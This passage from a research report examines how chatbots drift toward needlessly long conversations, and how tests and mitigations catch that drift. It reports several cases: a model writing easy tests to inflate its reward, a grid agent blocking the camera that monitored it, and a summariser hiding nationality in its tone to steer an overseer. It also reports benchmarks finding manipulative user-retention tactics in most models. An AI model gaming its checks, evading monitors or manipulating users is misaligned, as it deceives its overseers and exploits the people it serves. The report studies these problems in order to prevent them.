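Farquhar and colleagues tested the method without any users. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and the researchers rewarded it when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it earned high rewards for code that did poorly on better tests the researchers had held back. One-step training with the same rewards produced a model that scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

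In another experiment, a simple program had to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score by pushing in both. It did not learn to do this with one-step training.

The method cannot prevent reward hacking that needs only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A teaser is also a one-step hack if the label is whether the user writes back, because its reward does not depend on the chatbot's later replies. Many of the chatbot methods in earlier sections already score replies one at a time, so shortening the horizon would change little. The rule about approval could matter more. A user's reply, retry or return visit is an observed consequence, so a strict version of the method would exclude them all from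 the approval score.

This rule conflicts with hindsight feedback, and Farquhar and colleagues argue against using the approach of Liang and colleagues for future systems that surpass humans. They support this with an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from the summaries. They based each summary's approval score on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because this led the frozen model to decisions that earned more reward. Feedback based on simulated outcomes can therefore teach a model a strategy that the overseer does not notice.

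Hindsight feedback seems more promising for current chatbots than Farquhar and colleagues' method. Readers can recognise most hooks, so hidden plans are a less urgent problem than ratings that don't reflect what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues themselves don't recommend their method for today's systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

### Catching drift before release

Monitoring requires a test that detects the behaviour being monitored. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including one labelled user retention. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of them judged all the replies, including their own. The judges found user retention in 77% of the relevant replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

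Kran and colleagues define user retention as trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. A companion that claims to be the user's friend would fail the test, but the teaser about landlords would probably pass. The benchmark also cannot show whether anyone would have talked for longer, because each model gave only one reply per prompt.

Later benchmarks use whole conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, covering 809 behaviours. In each conversation, a simulated user with a hidden goal pressures the model, and a language model judges whether the behaviour occurred. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time.

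ImpactBench tests each behaviour by running six scenarios with each of ten models, for a total of 60 conversations. If the 1.7% figure refers to a single behaviour, it is one pass in 60. Experts judged that 71% of a sample of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab warns that the benchmark's scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

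A test that almost every model fails is also poorly suited to detecting drift. If a model already solicits engagement in 98% of test conversations, the next version can hardly score worse. A developer would learn more by sending ordinary opening messages to each release and counting the hooks in the replies, since that count would have room to rise.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, measures whether models respect users' wellbeing. Built In reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulation. ForkLog reports that even by default, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break. A test of single replies would miss this failure, because the same encouragement might be harmless at the start of a conversation.

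#### Counting the turns a task needs

*Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) counts how many replies a chatbot takes to complete a task. After each reply, a language model judges whether the chatbot has fully answered the original request. If not, a simulated user continues the conversation. Four unmodified models needed an average of 1.0 to 1.1 replies for everyday instructions and school mathematics problems. When the researchers altered the models' internal activations to prolong conversations, the models needed 7 to 10.

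The measure can therefore detect a large change, but Coalson and colleagues did not test whether it would detect a slight rise in needless questions. It also stops counting once the chatbot has answered the request, so if the chatbot finishes the tenant's letter and then adds a teaser, the count is still one. To measure the effect of teasers, a developer would need to let simulated users accept such offers and count the turns after completion separately.

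A chatbot could lower its count by guessing the tenant's country instead of asking, because the judge checks only that an answer is complete, not that it is correct. Developers should therefore compare the number of turns with the share of tasks that users complete successfully.

*UXBench Pro* (2026) uses simulated users to measure reply quality and task resolution separately. Assistants with better individual replies also tended to resolve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two rankings, but the measures diverged in conversations that the simulated users abandoned. At the end of those conversations, scores for progress towards the user's goal were very low, while scores for how well the replies suited the user remained moderate. The rule for when simulated users gave up may have produced part of this pattern. Still, a chatbot could plausibly become more pleasant to talk to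 without getting more done, and a test of reply quality alone might miss that.

#### Watching live conversations over time

Developers can also search their logs for behaviours that precede long conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, researchers predicted how many messages would follow each message based on whether it showed a particular behaviour, controlling for its position in the conversation. A developer could repeat this analysis for every release and investigate any behaviour that both predicts longer conversations and is becoming more common. The developer would still have to add or remove the behaviour at random to find out whether it makes conversations longer.

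A series of short A/B tests can miss gradual drift. Suppose each release makes conversations 1% longer, but a week-long test can detect only changes above 2%. Every release would pass, yet after ten releases conversations would be about 10% longer. The developer could measure the total change by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the original version throughout and comparing other users with them.

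None of the developers discussed in earlier sections has published such a comparison across many chatbot releases. A long-running control group would also have limitations. If the original version already used too many hooks, both groups would get them, so the comparison could miss them. Newer versions may lengthen conversations because they can handle harder tasks, and some people may leave if they are kept on an outdated chatbot. The comparison would measure the combined effect of all the changes between releases, so isolating the feedback loop would require another group whose chatbot trains on fresh data.

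### How strong the evidence is

Very few tests have looked at conversation lengthening itself. Cursor took steps to reduce needless questions and OpenAI took steps to reduce teasers, but neither company published figures on the effect. Coalson and colleagues tested preliminary defences against models that attackers had altered to prolong conversations, and found the defences largely ineffective. No study covered here has shown that a mitigation reduces needless turns for real users without making them less successful at their tasks.

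The table grades how directly each mitigation has been tested on the problem it targets, regardless of how well it worked. "Strong" means a randomised comparison on live users. "Moderate" means a controlled experiment with language models. "Weak" means a recommender simulation, theory alone, a test of a related problem, or a developer's report without a separate comparison.

| Mitigation | Where tested | Result | Evidence | Tested against conversation lengthening? |
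|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on a user signal, alongside other rewards | Live chatbot | Fewer needless goodbyes, but still more than without the signal | Strong | No |
| Feedback after consequences are known | Simulated users in training; 200 people in evaluation | Regret rate of 23% instead of 64% | Moderate | No |
| Fresh data | Language models without users; theory | Limited model collapse, with mixed results for small shares | Moderate | No |
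| Fixed starting and reference model | Language models without users; theory | Traits mostly stopped growing | Moderate | No |
| Persona-vector screening | Real chat logs, without live users | Identified replies that taught unwanted traits | Moderate | No |
| Judge filters | Simulated users | Often reduced harm, sometimes made it subtler | Moderate | No |
| Mixed-in safety data | Simulated users | Little reduction in harm | Moderate | No |
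| One-step optimisation with foresighted approval | Language models and a grid program, without users | Prevented reward hacking that needs several steps | Moderate | No |
| Counting turns per completed task | Simulated users | Detected models altered to prolong conversations | Moderate | Yes, but only as a way to detect it |
| Equal weight per conversation | Language-model training without a feedback loop | Helped restore short answers to long inputs | Weak | No, only answer length |
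| Ceiling on reward scores | Live chatbot, without a separate comparison | Engagement recovered, but two successful releases exceeded the ceiling | Weak | No, engagement was the goal |
| Removing stock phrases from training data | Live chatbot, without a separate comparison | Helped reduce repetitive phrases by 60% | Weak | No |
| Cursor's change to its reward | Live coding assistant | Company reported stable behaviour, without figures | Weak | Partly, through needless questions |
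| OpenAI's update against teasers | Live chatbot | Company announced a reduction, without figures | Weak | Partly, through teasers |
| OpenAI's sycophancy tests before release | Used for live releases | No published comparison | Weak | No |
| Benchmarks of user-retention tactics | Test prompts and simulated users | Found the tactics in most models, but did not test whether this prevents drift | Weak | Partly, through requests to continue |
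| Causal adjustment of logs | Simulated recommender users | Prediction error 9% lower | Weak | No |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Simulated recommender users | Smaller shifts, with about 14–30% less engagement | Weak | No |
| Moving learners between copies of an environment | Simulations | Worked in simple tests, but not in a recommender | Weak | No |
| Penalising or rescaling predictions | Theory | Prevents runaway scores, but can fail when feedback is uneven | Weak | No |
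| Long-running control group | No published test across many chatbot releases | Unknown | None | No |
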